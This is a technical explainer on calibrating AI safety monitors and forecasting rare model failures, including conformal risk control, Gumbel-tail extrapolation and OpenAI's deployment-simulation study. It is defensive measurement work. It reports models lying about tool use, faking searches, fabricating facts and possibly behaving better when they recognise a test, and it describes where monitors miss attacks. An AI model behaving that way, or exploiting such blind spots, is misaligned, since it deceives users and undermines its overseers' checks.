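The imaginary case matters most when there are few real ones. With 100 cases and a 5% target, a developer who left it out would allow five misses, and the expected miss rate would be 6/101, or 5.9%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) attributes this shortcut's failure to random variation in the measured losses. With 50 cases and a 1% target, the imaginary case alone contributes 1/51, or about 2%, so the developer has to flag everything.

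Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, where the loss is the share of a polyp's pixels that the model misses. They set a target of 10%, calibrated on 1,000 images and measured the loss on another 781, then repeated this with 1,000 random splits of the data. The loss averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. A large share of the splits must therefore have exceeded 10%, although some of that variation comes from the test images rather than the threshold.

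The average share missed can also hide whether the misses are spread out or concentrated. A loss of 10% could mean that the model misses the edges of every polyp, or that it finds nine polyps perfectly and overlooks the tenth. The second result would worry a doctor much more. Similarly, a monitor that finds 90% of harmful steps on average might miss every harmful step in one transcript out of ten. If detecting one step is enough to stop the agent, the developer should count a transcript as missed only when the monitor finds none of its harmful steps.

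#### Is an average good enough?

*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) distinguishes conformal risk control from methods that keep the expected loss below a limit with a chosen probability over the calibration data. The choice between them determines whether the threshold is the tenth-lowest or the fifth-lowest score.

Controlling the average miss rate may be enough for someone responsible for many monitors, each calibrated on its own data, because monitors with miss rates above 5% are balanced by those below. A company with a single monitor has no others to offset a high miss rate. If it has promised a miss rate of at most 5%, setting the threshold at the tenth-lowest score leaves a 46% chance that the true rate is above 5% and stays there for as long as the threshold is in use. The company should use the fifth-lowest score and accept the extra false alarms.

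### Learn then Test

Some error rates can rise when a monitor becomes more cautious. Suppose a monitor clears 100 requests and 2 of them are dangerous, so its false omission rate is 2%. If a lower threshold flags another 20 requests, all safe, the rate rises to 2 in 80, or 2.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their method can let such a rate exceed its target by an arbitrary amount. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) restores a guarantee for a limited list of thresholds, provided the calibration set is large enough relative to the list.

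An earlier method doesn't need the loss to move in one direction. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test:

1. List the candidate thresholds without looking at the calibration data.
2. For each one, start from the assumption that its error rate is above the limit α.
3. Calculate a *p-value*, which measures how surprising the calibration results would be under that assumption. For simple errors, it is the chance of seeing so few if the true rate were exactly α.
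4. Certify the thresholds whose p-values are low enough after a correction for the number of candidates.
5. Choose the most useful certified threshold. If there are none, don't deploy the monitor on the strength of this test.

The correction is necessary because each candidate has its own chance of passing by luck. The simplest, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the allowed chance of error by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates and 95% confidence overall, each has to pass at the 0.05% level instead of 5%. Showing that an error rate is below 1% then takes 757 error-free cases instead of 299.

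*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids this drawback when the developer can guess which thresholds are safest. The developer tests the candidates in a fixed order, usually the most cautious first, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5% because the procedure certifies a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one in the sequence, which happens at most 5% of the time. For the miss rate, this gives the same answer as the ranking method if the candidates are close together. With 199 dangerous cases and a 5% limit, the developer can raise the threshold as long as the model misses no more than four of them.

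#### Certifying the false omission rate

Messoudi and Mansar apply Learn then Test to the false omission rate. They study "System One" models, which are fast and return a decision score instead of writing text, as well as more specialised classifiers. The six datasets cover harmful prompts, unsafe behaviour by agents, and irrelevant documents. For each of 47 combinations of model and dataset, they set six limits on the false omission rate, from 5% to 50%, and compare three ways of choosing the threshold.

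The naive rule treats the scores as probabilities, so for a 5% limit it clears everything that scores below 0.05. The empirical rule uses the threshold with the fewest false alarms among those that meet the limit on the calibration data. Learn then Test used fixed-sequence testing with 90% confidence.

| Rule | Combinations with a measurable result, out of 282 | Share over the limit on test data | Average excess, in points | Largest excess, in points |
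|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 | 73.3 |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Learn then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 | 3.5 |

The empirical rule fails about as often as expected, because it pushes the threshold as far as the limit allows, much like using the tenth-lowest score. The true error rate is therefore about as likely to be above the limit as below it. The naive rule exceeds the limit less often but by much more, because the scores can be badly wrong. On one collection of prompts, with a limit of 15%, a model called Span-01 cleared 95% of the harmless prompts, but 61% of all the prompts it cleared were harmful.

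The 7.8% is only an indirect check of the 90% guarantee. The test sets had between 250 and 1,050 cases, so some thresholds may have exceeded the limit on the test data by chance. Many of the 282 combinations also share data. The three rules are not compared on the same combinations, because Learn then Test returned no threshold for 129 of them, presumably among the hardest.

Keeping the guarantee meant accepting those 129 refusals. At a limit of 5%, Learn then Test certified a threshold for only 10 of the 47 combinations, partly because of sample size. Certifying a 5% limit with 90% confidence takes at least 45 cleared cases, even if none of them is an error. Messoudi and Mansar skip thresholds that clear too few cases, because otherwise the sequence would often fail at its first and most cautious candidate. When no threshold is certified, their system flags every request.

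A better model can also fix the problem. Fine-tuning a small model called Kev on about 10,000 examples raised the number of certified combinations from 13 to 31 out of 36.

These limits would mean little for a monitor of rare dangers. In each dataset, between 44% and 67% of the test cases belonged to the class the models were meant to catch. In the invented monitor's traffic, only 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, so clearing every request would give a false omission rate of 0.01%, well under a 5% limit. To show that the monitor's own rate is below 1 in 198,000, an auditor would have to check about 593,000 cleared requests without finding a dangerous one. A certified false omission rate also stops being valid when prevalence changes. For rare dangers, a bound on the miss rate is usually easier to obtain and more informative.

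#### Certifying accepted predictions

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) certifies the error rate among predictions that a system accepts, while passing the rest to a person or a slower model. The paper tests this on an image classifier that was right 93% of the time, comparing five measures of confidence, 21 thresholds for each and three sizes of calibration set. That makes 315 rules, so with a Bonferroni correction each rule's bound has to hold with 99.98% confidence for all of them to hold together with 95% confidence.

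With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 5%, the best rule accepted 846 images, of which 15 were wrong. Gogulapati keeps three numbers separate:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Target error rate | 5% |
| Upper bound from the calibration images | 4.03% |
| Error rate observed on 8,482 accepted test images | 2.05% |

The certificate is based on the upper bound. The observed 2.05% is a good estimate of the error rate, but it comes from a single sample and makes no allowance for chance. If this had been the only rule tested, the upper bound would have been about 2.7%, so trying 315 rules added about 1.3 percentage points.

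With 250 calibration images, two of the five measures had no rule that met the 5% target. After the correction, a rule has to accept at least 171 images without a mistake, more than two-thirds of the calibration set. Gogulapati reports these cases as "not certified" and leaves their error rate undefined. A system that accepts nothing makes no mistakes, so recording its error rate as zero would make the worst measures look perfect.

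He also points out that testing a second target, of 10%, needs no further correction, because the same upper bounds apply to both. Developers should therefore publish the bound itself, not just whether the monitor passed. An operator with a stricter limit can then check the bound against that limit without running a new test.

### Guarantees on false alarms say nothing about misses

A certificate is easier to get for false alarms than for misses because safe cases are plentiful. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, set thresholds for email filters using 2,000 legitimate emails and the same ranking argument, so that at most 1% of legitimate emails should trigger an intervention on average. They compared this with an ordinary threshold, tuned on validation data to meet the same 1% target:

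| Scoring model | Distinct scores | Ordinary threshold: false alarms | Ordinary threshold: misses | Conformal threshold: false alarms | Conformal threshold: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on similar emails | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, untrained for the task | 11 | 4.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, untrained for the task | 10 | 1.5% | 11.3% | 0.1% | 43.6% |

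All three conformal thresholds kept false alarms within the guaranteed limit, but the last filter missed 44% of phishing and spam. Bista and colleagues state clearly that their guarantee doesn't cover misses and that they wouldn't deploy this filter. But a customer who read only that a filter had a "guaranteed 1% error rate" might not realise that the guarantee covers only false alarms.

GPT-4o did so badly partly because it gave only ten different scores. Many emails shared each score, so the threshold could move only in large jumps, and the first threshold that met the limit was far stricter than necessary. When the researchers let the model's answers vary at random and averaged three of them, the number of different scores rose to 105. The miss rate was 27%, compared with 72% when they used only one of these varying answers, and the false alarm rate was about 0.5% in both cases.

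Calibrating on dangerous emails would limit misses but not false alarms. A developer who needs to limit both can set the threshold from the dangerous cases and then use separate safe cases to put an upper bound on the false alarm rate. The chances that either limit fails add up, so with 199 dangerous cases, setting the threshold at the fifth-lowest score uses 2.7 percentage points of a total error allowance of 5%, leaving 2.3 for the false alarm bound. If that bound is above what the reviewers can handle, raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses, so the developer needs a better monitor or more safe cases to tighten the bound.

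### Average coverage can abandon the dangerous class

Conformal prediction often gives each case a set of possible labels instead of a single answer. A 90% guarantee means that the set contains the true label for at least 90% of cases on average. If danger is rare, a model can meet this guarantee even when its sets omit the true label for most of the dangerous cases.

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, measured this problem in models that predict the properties of possible drugs. They used a 90% target and averaged the results over ten random splits of each dataset:

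| Property predicted | Share in the rarer class | Rarer class covered, one threshold | Rarer class covered, one threshold per class | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a disease-related enzyme | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 → 1.23 |
| Enters the brain from the blood | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 → 1.26 |
| Triggers a cell stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 → 1.49 |
| Fails clinical trials as toxic | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 → 1.75 |

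In the last row, a method that labelled every compound non-toxic would be right 92% of the time, which is above the target. The real method nearly did this, and covered only 4.2% of the toxic compounds.

The size of the failure follows from the average. If coverage is 90% overall, then

rarer class's shortfall × its share = commoner class's surplus × its share.

For entry into the brain, the more common class had 98.1% coverage, a surplus of 8.1 points, and 3.26 times as many cases as the rarer class. The equation predicts a shortfall of about 26 points in the rarer class, and the measured shortfall was 25. The equation shows how a small surplus in the more common class can offset a large shortfall in the rarer one, but not why the model favours the more common class.

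The usual remedy is *class-conditional* calibration, which sets a separate threshold for each class using only that class's calibration cases. It raised the rarer class's coverage to between 89.4% and 94.6% in the three less balanced datasets, and changed almost nothing in the enzyme dataset, where coverage was already close to the target. The last column shows the drawback. Each set can contain at most two labels, so an average of 1.75 means that at least three-quarters of the compounds received both "toxic" and "non-toxic". A laboratory would have to test these compounds, because the model could not classify them. The new thresholds revealed how common such cases were but did not make the model better at recognising toxic compounds.

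The toxicity result is also based on very few cases. Each split had about 28 toxic compounds for calibration, and it takes 29 to be 95% confident of missing at most 10%. The class-conditional guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so a laboratory using one set could do considerably worse.

The 199-case rule is already class-conditional because it uses only dangerous cases, but a monitor could still keep its overall miss rate below 5% while missing most attacks of an uncommon kind. A developer who wants a 5% ceiling for each of ten kinds, with 95% confidence in all ten at once, needs 104 cases of each kind without a miss. That is 1,040 cases in total, compared with 59 for a single overall ceiling.

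### What remains when the cases change

The average guarantees assume that calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable. The Clopper–Pearson bound, the 95% version of the ranking rule and Learn then Test assume that the cases are independent draws from one source. Real use often differs from the test data in ways that break both assumptions, and attackers break them deliberately when they search for requests that get through. A larger calibration set makes the guarantee more precise for the source the set came from, but doesn't extend the guarantee to a new source.

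Bista and colleagues bound how much a change in the data can weaken the guarantee. Their bound uses the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in any event's probability between two data sources. If this distance is ε, an average guarantee of α weakens to α + ε. Suppose that 20% of dangerous requests come from a new kind of attack that the monitor always misses, while it still misses 5% of the rest. Its miss rate is then 24%, just inside the bound of 25%. The bound helps only if developers can put a believable upper limit on ε, and few can do this for attacks they haven't seen.

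A developer who knows how the data changed can preserve more of the guarantee. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that aren't exchangeable and includes the false negative rate among its examples. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* uses importance weights. For example, if one kind of attack grows from 10% to 20% of the total, each calibration case of that kind should count for more. Weighting can't help with a kind of attack that is missing from the calibration set, because there are no cases to weight.

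*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built from safe data alone, so it does not depend on known attacks. It flags inputs whose internal representations look unusual, and may therefore catch kinds of danger that nobody has labelled. On Llama 3 8B, the paper's simpler version had an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.972 for a probe trained on both safe and unsafe examples. Safe data can support a guarantee on such a detector's false alarms, but a guarantee on its misses still requires dangerous cases that are representative of those it will face in use.

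Changing the monitor also ends the guarantee, even if the requests stay the same. An update can reorder the scores, so the old fifth-lowest score no longer has special meaning. Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the updated model, collecting fresh calibration cases and scoring them with it before deployment.

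## Test forecasts of how often an AI system will fail

If an AI system answers 1,000 test queries without a failure, the developer can be fairly confident only that it fails on fewer than 3 queries in 1,000. Even at 3 failures per million queries, a system that answered a billion queries a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. To forecast such low rates before release, developers can measure how close the worst test queries came to causing a failure and extrapolate, or they can have the new model respond to real past conversations. Researchers have compared both kinds of forecast with later outcomes, which shows whether the forecasts tend to be too low.

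### Extrapolating from near misses

A language model's output is partly random, so a model may refuse a query a million times and then give a dangerous answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. A tester who looks at one reply per query can't tell a probability of one in a million from zero. But the model assigns a probability to every word it might write, so the tester can calculate the probability of a particular dangerous reply without seeing the model produce it.

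Their method, the *Gumbel-tail forecast*, works like this:

1. Calculate the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For the i-th highest, estimate the share of all queries that score at least as high as i/m.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: log(share) = aψ + b.
5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score at which the share is 1/n, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
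6. Convert that score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). This is the forecast for the most dangerous query in the deployment.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth-highest probability is 10⁻⁶, the highest is 10⁻⁴, and the scores in between lie on a straight line. Increasing the number of queries tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, has then reduced the size of the exponent by one third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase also reduces it by one third. The exponent's size falls to 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000, so the forecast probability for the worst query is about 0.2% in 10,000 queries and 1.7% in 100,000.

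The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The largest values from many distributions follow one of three general shapes. For the Gumbel shape, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores have this shape.

They also use the line to forecast the share of queries whose probability of failure exceeds some threshold, and the chance that a whole deployment produces at least one failure. That chance can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

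To test the forecasts, the team had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The baseline, a *log-normal* forecast, fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries instead of fitting a line to the ten highest scores.

| | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
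|---|---|---|
| Worst query: forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Worst query: average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold: average error, in powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure: average error, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but a few very bad forecasts account for much of it. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of these errors were between two tiny probabilities, since the average difference between forecast and truth was below two percentage points. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error by 0.7 powers of ten but hardly improved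 the log-normal forecast.

A forecast of a serious danger should lean high. Jones and colleagues treat the 34% rate of under-prediction as a bias to fix, because an unbiased forecast would be too low half the time. But 34% is still well above the 10% that is best when under-prediction is nine times as harmful as over-prediction. The log-normal forecast under-predicts much more often, because ordinary queries largely determine its bell curve, although the worst case depends on unusual ones.

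The test was easier than a real deployment because the test queries and the later queries came from the same source, and nobody adapted their queries after seeing what worked. The main results also count only one exact wording of each dangerous answer. This probability takes little compute to calculate, but it leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled full replies and counted any that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

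### Why the forecast usually errs high, and when it errs low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, split the error of the Gumbel-tail forecast into parts. If the error is the forecast score minus the highest score in the deployment, then

**error = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + a remainder.**

The *rank term* comes from estimating a line from only ten points. It would exist even if the true relationship were a straight line, and on average it makes the forecast too high. This is partly because the method fits the line to predict a query's rank from its score, then uses the line in reverse to get a score from a rank. When the ten points are scattered, this gives a steeper extrapolation than fitting the line to predict score from rank. Based on a calculation from Schwarzer and Niekum's figures, the forecast climbs about 32% too fast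 on average.

The excess is easiest to understand as a larger deployment. If the true relationship is straight, a forecast for 100,000 queries based on 1,000 is, on average, about right for 460,000:

| Deployment size ÷ test size | The average forecast would suit a deployment |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 times as large |
| 100 | 4.6 times as large |
| 1,000 | 9.6 times as large |

Schwarzer and Niekum confirmed the rank term with a million simulated forecasts at each ratio. The term is only an average, so a single forecast can still be too low if the ten highest scores happen to be unusually low or close together.

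The *curvature term* can have either sign. A straight line overshoots if the highest score's growth slows as the number of queries increases, and undershoots if that growth speeds up.

The *occupancy term* makes the forecast too low. It applies when a rare and especially dangerous kind of query is missing from the test but present in the deployment. If this kind makes up a share ε of all queries, the chance of that happening is approximately

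e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−nε)).

If a dangerous kind of query makes up 1 in 10,000 queries, there is a 90% chance that a test of 1,000 queries will miss it and a deployment of 100,000 will include it. The ten highest test scores then come entirely from ordinary queries, so they contain no information about the dangerous kind. The forecast is too low by the gap between the scores of the worst dangerous query and the worst ordinary one. The rank term biases forecasts upward on average, but that bias may be far too small to offset this error.

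To see which effects dominate in practice, Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They used 5,000 conversations to forecast the highest value among 50,000 for five measures, including the length of a reply and its toxicity. The average forecast was too high for four of the five. Some of these measures appear to have a natural ceiling, so the forecast line keeps rising after the real values level off. This is fairly weak evidence about safety failures, because a long reply isn't a failure. Schwarzer and Niekum also point out that the economic cost of failures may have more extreme values than anything they measured, which would tend to make forecasts too low.

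### Training a model to fail predictably

Since two of these terms depend on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum tried changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly divided a pool of queries into a small test set and a large "deployment", forecast the highest scores in the deployment, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

Without a safeguard, this training often made models predictable by making them worse. In one example, a model had to keep a password secret. Before training, the forecast chance of it leaking the password on its most dangerous prompt was about 35%, while the true chance was 93%. After training, both were 98%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any training signal that would raise the risk on an individual query.

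Their main password experiment used this safeguard on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. They used 44 prompts to forecast leaks across 891. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that a computer search had optimised against the model, so the 44 usually contained none and the 891 contained about three. On passwords not seen in training, the safeguard reduced the typical forecast error from a factor of about 57 to a factor of 1.8. Ordinary safety training, which lowers the chance of a leak, made the worst prompt equally safe, but it improved the forecasts much less and changed the model's replies to unrelated prompts over 100 times as much.

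The benefit was much smaller in a larger model. With Qwen3-8B, the typical error fell from a factor of about 12 to a factor of 9, and Schwarzer and Niekum ran the experiment only three times. Forecasts for this model were more accurate than those for the small model before training, which left less room for improvement, but they were less accurate after training.

In the second experiment, a simulated agent crossed an 8 × 8 grid. About 1 layout in 650 was full of traps, and the forecasts extrapolated from 96 layouts to 1,920. The new method reduced the squared forecast error 14-fold, about the same as the 15-fold reduction from ordinary training. It did better only after a further correction based on how far earlier forecasts had missed, which brought the reduction to 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for ordinary training. The new method also improved the agent's worst result more than ordinary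 training did.

Both experiments trained the model on examples of the rare failure, then tested it with new passwords but the same types of attack. The results don't show that this training would help with a failure nobody has discovered, which is when the occupancy term harms forecasts most. Correcting the forecasts afterwards can't solve that problem. Two tests may produce the same ten scores when only one deployment contains a dangerous kind of query, so no adjustment based on those scores can tell the deployments apart.

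### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *deployment simulation* replaces invented test queries with conversations from real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
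3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have an AI grader check every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour, using fixed instructions. The rates it finds are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and the others include inventing facts and lying about using tools. For the main test, the team forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave by replaying conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. They also made forecasts for two earlier releases after the fact.

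The team registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the final forecasts were blind, but they came too late to inform the decision to launch.

#### Right about direction, no better than the old rates overall

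The most quoted result is that the simulation correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. Each case pairs a category of disallowed content with one of three releases, and in all 13 the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's comparison method, Challenging Prompts, tests the new model on prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It exists only for disallowed content, so the comparison is limited to that. It was right in 7 of the 13 cases, and three of its six mistakes were ties on extremist content, where it found no failures in either model. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

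In its one mistake among the 13, the simulation underestimated the risk. It predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce less disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.1, but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts of failure rates. But many rates change little between releases, so a developer could also do well by assuming that the new model will behave like the old one. Measured by log loss on GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better than this simple rule in 11 of 20 categories, although its average over all replies was slightly worse.

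Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Developers most need to foresee large changes. But nobody knows in advance which categories will change a lot, and choosing them afterwards biases the comparison against the old rates, which are wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in every one of them.

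The simulation did predict one important change, a rise in how often the model lied about its tools. GPT-5.2 did so in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual figure was 207.

#### The large errors were all under-predictions

The appendix gives the forecast and the outcome for every category. For GPT-5.4, 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low, 7 were too high and one was exact to the published decimal. A split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time by chance, so the count alone doesn't show that the forecasts lean low. The sizes are more worrying. Five forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. This table shows those five, the success on tools and the two largest over-predictions, with all rates per 100,000 replies:

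| Category | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times too low |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 times too low |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 times too low |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times too low |
| Claims real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 times too low |
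| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 times too low |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 times too high |
| Claims background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.5 times too high |

Chance explains some of this. The team had about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations to replay, so a forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 is based on two or three failures. But chance can't explain the result for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. At the real rate, 200,000 replies would have contained about 70 cases, while the forecast implies about three.

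Williams and colleagues looked for the cause of the errors by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This removes any difference between old and new conversations, so a realistic simulation should reproduce the real rates, but theirs didn't for the categories with the largest errors. They calculate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was generating the replies through different software from the live product, and they say they have since corrected this. Calculator hacking also depends on the browser, so an unrealistic browser tool may have contributed.

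This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the fix came after the GPT-5.4 test, so it still needs testing on another release. Developers also can't assume that unrealistic simulations err in the same direction. For example, a simulation that leaves out tool failures might hide misbehaviour, while one that adds artificial failures might provoke it.

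Williams and colleagues mostly describe errors with a *symmetric multiplicative error*, which divides the larger of the forecast and the true rate by the smaller. A forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 against a true rate of 35.2 scores 21, and so does the reverse. But with a launch limit of 10 per 100,000, the first error would be fail-dangerous and the second fail-safe.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

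A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, and the forecast will then be too low. Williams and colleagues compared how often GPT-5.2 showed signs of this in real conversations, in replayed ones and in conventional tests:

| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the record as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
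| The model's reasoning mentions that its alignment is being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| The model reasons about how others will check or grade it | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

Replayed conversations were much closer to real ones than any conventional test was. This is good evidence that replaying conversations removes obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions. But the comparison only tested GPT-5.2 on its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues conversations that contain an older model's replies, and it might notice the difference in style. The comparison also can't detect a model that recognises a test without revealing it in its reasoning.

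Simulation is harder when an AI agent edits files or sends messages, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could do real damage. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the team instead used another model, the simulator, to generate the tools' responses. A third model then compared each simulated session with the real one. At first, it labeled the simulated session as real only 12% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after the team gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. But realistic-looking sessions are only indirect evidence that the forecast rates are correct.

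### What outside auditors can do with public conversations

Only OpenAI has its users' recent conversations. To test whether outsiders could use the same method, the team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat with three GPT-5 models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category.

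Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An auditor could use such forecasts to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to check a failure rate against a precise limit. The errors were about 37 times as large in the categories most relevant to agents, such as false claims about finished work, probably because WildChat contains few conversations of that kind.

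Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, because a confident answer alone gives the grader little evidence that the model was uncertain.

### One failure in ten million uses

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model will cause some disaster once in every ten million uses. At that rate, a simulation of a million replies has only about a 10% chance of containing one case. If it contains none, the upper bound on the rate is about 3 per million, which is still 30 times the rate the developer is worried about. A developer relying on counting alone would need about 30 million replies without a failure to show that the rate is below one in ten million. OpenAI accepts that its simulation can't be expected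 to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

Whether extrapolation can do better depends on where the failures come from. A failure rate of one in ten million could mean that every ordinary query has a tiny chance of getting a disastrous reply, or that one query in ten million is of a special kind that always gets one.

| Method | Tiny chance on every ordinary query | Certain failure on one rare kind of query |
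|---|---|---|
| Simulation with 1 million replies | About a 10% chance of finding a case | About a 10% chance, if users already send that kind |
| Gumbel-tail forecast | Can measure the tiny probability, if the tester knows what reply to look for | Almost certain to miss it |
| Training for predictable failures | Not designed for this | Helps only if the developer already has examples |

The Gumbel-tail forecast is most useful when ordinary queries each have a tiny chance of causing a failure. A tester can calculate that a specified reply has a one-in-ten-million chance without sampling ten million replies. The forecast is still an extrapolation. Jones and colleagues tested it on deployments at most about a thousand times as large as the test, so forecasting for ten million queries at that ratio would take a test of 10,000 queries. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but nobody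 has checked it against outcomes at those scales.

To find failures on rare kinds of query, the developer needs to know where to look. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more conversations from risky groups, then weighting the results by how common those groups are. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that this sort of sampling has to cover every region where failures occur, and finding those regions is usually the purpose of the test. A new feature can also create kinds of query that no old conversation contains. None of these methods can therefore rule out a one-in-ten-million failure of an unknown kind, so a developer who reports a very low forecast should explain which kinds of query it covers.

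### A fair test of a forecast

The developer should register the forecasts, the grading instructions and the scoring rule before release, and keep every version. In OpenAI's case, the p-value for the simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts was 13% with the forecasts made before release and 0.6% with the revised ones. It rose to 4.7% after the team corrected a mistake that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was. Someone who saw only the 0.6% figure would have thought the evidence much stronger. Williams and colleagues publish all three figures and say the last shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

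Next, the developer should compare the forecasts with the previous model's rates and report the two directions of error separately. These figures for GPT-5.4 come from the rates in the appendix:

| | Simulation | Previous model's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts too low | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Too low by more than a factor of 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Too high by more than a factor of 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Worst under-prediction | 21 times | 5 times |
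| Worst over-prediction | 1.5 times | 4.7 times |
| Typical error, ignoring direction (geometric mean) | 1.75 times | 1.80 times |

If each error is measured by the logarithm of the factor by which the forecast was off, and under-predictions and over-predictions count equally, the simulation is very slightly better than the old rates. The old rates are better if an under-prediction counts more than about 1.3 times as much as an over-prediction by the same factor. This threshold depends heavily on the calculator hacking category and would rise to about nine without it. One release is therefore too little evidence to choose between the two forecasts, and a cautious developer could use the higher one in each category.

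The scoring rule should also reflect how harmful each category is. Log loss averaged over all replies gives most weight to common misbehaviour. In the comparison with the old rates, fabricated facts counted over 70 times as much as extremism, although the simulation's forecast for extremism was wrong by a larger factor. A developer who cares more about extremism has to give it more weight or report it separately.

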